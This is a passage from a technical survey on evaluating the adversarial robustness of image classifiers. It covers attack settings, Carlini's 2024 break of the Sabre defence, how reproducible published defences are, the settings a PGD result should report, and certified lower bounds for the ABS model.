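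The test of deep neural rejection also shows why attacking with only one loss is not enough. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with the DLR loss. Far from the training data, this model gives all classes nearly the same score, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes extremely small and the loss saturates.

An attack can get stuck far from the image and still work well close to it, so a failure without a budget does not show how wrong the accuracy measured at a small budget is. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size on six published robust models, using ten images for each. It failed on two to five images for five of the models and on all ten for a model by Stutz and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable, which seems right for the Stutz model. Auto-PGD left that model with 90% accuracy at 8/255,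 but Scionis and colleagues measured 0.0% with AutoAttack on a model from the same group, possibly with different weights. For ordinary adversarially trained models, stronger attacks have lowered accuracy at 8/255 only slightly.

### How far later work follows the advice

Weak evaluations continued after the guidelines, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 by breaking thirteen defences. In a 2024 case, the fault was visible from the published figures alone. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Sabre's paper reported 92.66% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough for an attacker to turn every image grey. On a speech dataset, it reported 83.57% accuracy without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of these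 results, and its answers identified both results as suspicious.

The cause was one line of code that used BPDA to replace the gradient of Sabre's input filter with that of the identity function, even though the filter already had a useful gradient. When Carlini removed the replacement and ran 100 steps, accuracy on MNIST fell to 0%. The same correction gave 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Carlini then broke each of the developers' next three versions by changing a single line or setting, although the second version kept some robustness on MNIST because it made every pixel black or white. The paper also omitted adaptive attacks, gradient-free attacks and random noise, all of which the guidelines recommend.

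Other papers do refer to the checklist, with varying care. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which must have been added later, answers it item by item. It lists PGD, Carlini-Wagner and one attack designed for the model as adaptive attacks, but only the last is adaptive in the guidelines' sense. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist as its reason for running AutoAttack, which it did at several L∞ budgets on 1,024 images per model. This follows the advice on diverse attacks and multiple budgets, but not the advice on adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their retest of a 2024 defence that AutoAttack alone is not sufficient.

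The guidelines also ask developers to release their code and trained models. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the code for all thirteen defences they studied, either publicly or on request. But available code may not run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied defence papers with public code and could reproduce only 46, after up to a few hours' work on each. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions, and they stress that this does not make the papers wrong. However, a later evaluator often cannot check such papers without a great deal of work. *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on language models, attributes some of the slow progress on small perturbations to unrigorous evaluations.

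### Settings to publish with a PGD result

"Accuracy under PGD" has no definite meaning until the reader knows:

- the norm, the budget and the scale of the pixel values;
- the loss, and which classes the attack targeted, if any;
- the step length, any rule for changing it, and the number of steps;
- the number of starting points and how the attack chose them;
- whether the attack kept any misclassified point it met or returned only the last point;
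- any replacement or averaging of gradients;
- the library and its version;
- the number of test images, how the evaluator selected them, and the clean accuracy.

As earlier sections showed, several of these settings can change a result by tens of points. The library also matters because some implementations have faults. Cinà and colleagues found implementations that crashed, misnumbered the classes, or could not use a different ε for each image.

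A written description of an attack can be inaccurate, so a report should include the code. In the SecML-Torch tutorial on k-winners-take-all, the text describes an attack with ε = 0.03 and 50 steps, but the code uses 8/255 and 100 steps. Averaging gradients over 300 nearby points lowered accuracy on the tutorial's five images from the 60% reported earlier to 20%.

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long table of nearly identical ones. They also ask developers to release the weights they tested. Publishing the smallest adversarial distance found for each image helps too, because a later evaluator can then run one new attack and keep the smaller distance for each image without rerunning the old attacks.

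### Lower bounds from certification

An attack that finds an adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimal distance r∗(x), and a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. If an attack finds an example at 0.05 and a verifier proves that there is none within 0.02, then r∗(x) is greater than 0.02 and at most 0.05. Whether the model is robust on this image at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is still unknown. Over a test set, the share of certified images is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the share that survives every attack is an upper bound.

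Schott and colleagues derived such a bound for ABS, the version of their MNIST model that does not turn pixels black or white. For each digit class, the model generates the image most like the input, and it chooses the class that explains the input best. If we ignore a term for how typical the generated image is, this is the class with the closest image. Let that image lie at an L2 distance a from the input for the true class and d for a rival. A perturbation of length ε can increase the first distance to at most a + ε and reduce the second to at least d − ε. The rival cannot win while a + ε < d − ε, so with one rival

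r∗(x) ≥ (d − a) / 2

If a is 2 and d is 5, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change the label. With several rival classes, the smallest of these bounds applies. Computing the bound requires finding the closest image that the rival class can generate. Schott and colleagues search for it numerically, so their figures are estimates, not strict proofs.

The mean lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. The median distances found by attacks were 2.3 and 1.3, which are 3.3 and 2.2 times the respective bounds. Comparing a mean with a median is imprecise, but the gap is clearly wide. It can be much narrower for a network trained with verification in mind, such as the MNIST model whose robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%.

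These are small models on an easy dataset. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that proving robustness is often intractable for arbitrary networks, even those of modest size. Most practical methods required a network designed for them, and the best uncertified defences often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than certified ones. A certificate also covers only the images the verifier examined, not new ones.

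For the 30 current models that Scionis and colleagues tested, their attacks and AutoAttack give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 67.8%, so these tests alone show only that the model's true robust accuracy is between 0% and 67.8%. Stronger attacks have had little effect on similar models, which is a reason to expect a value near the top of that range but doesn't prove it.
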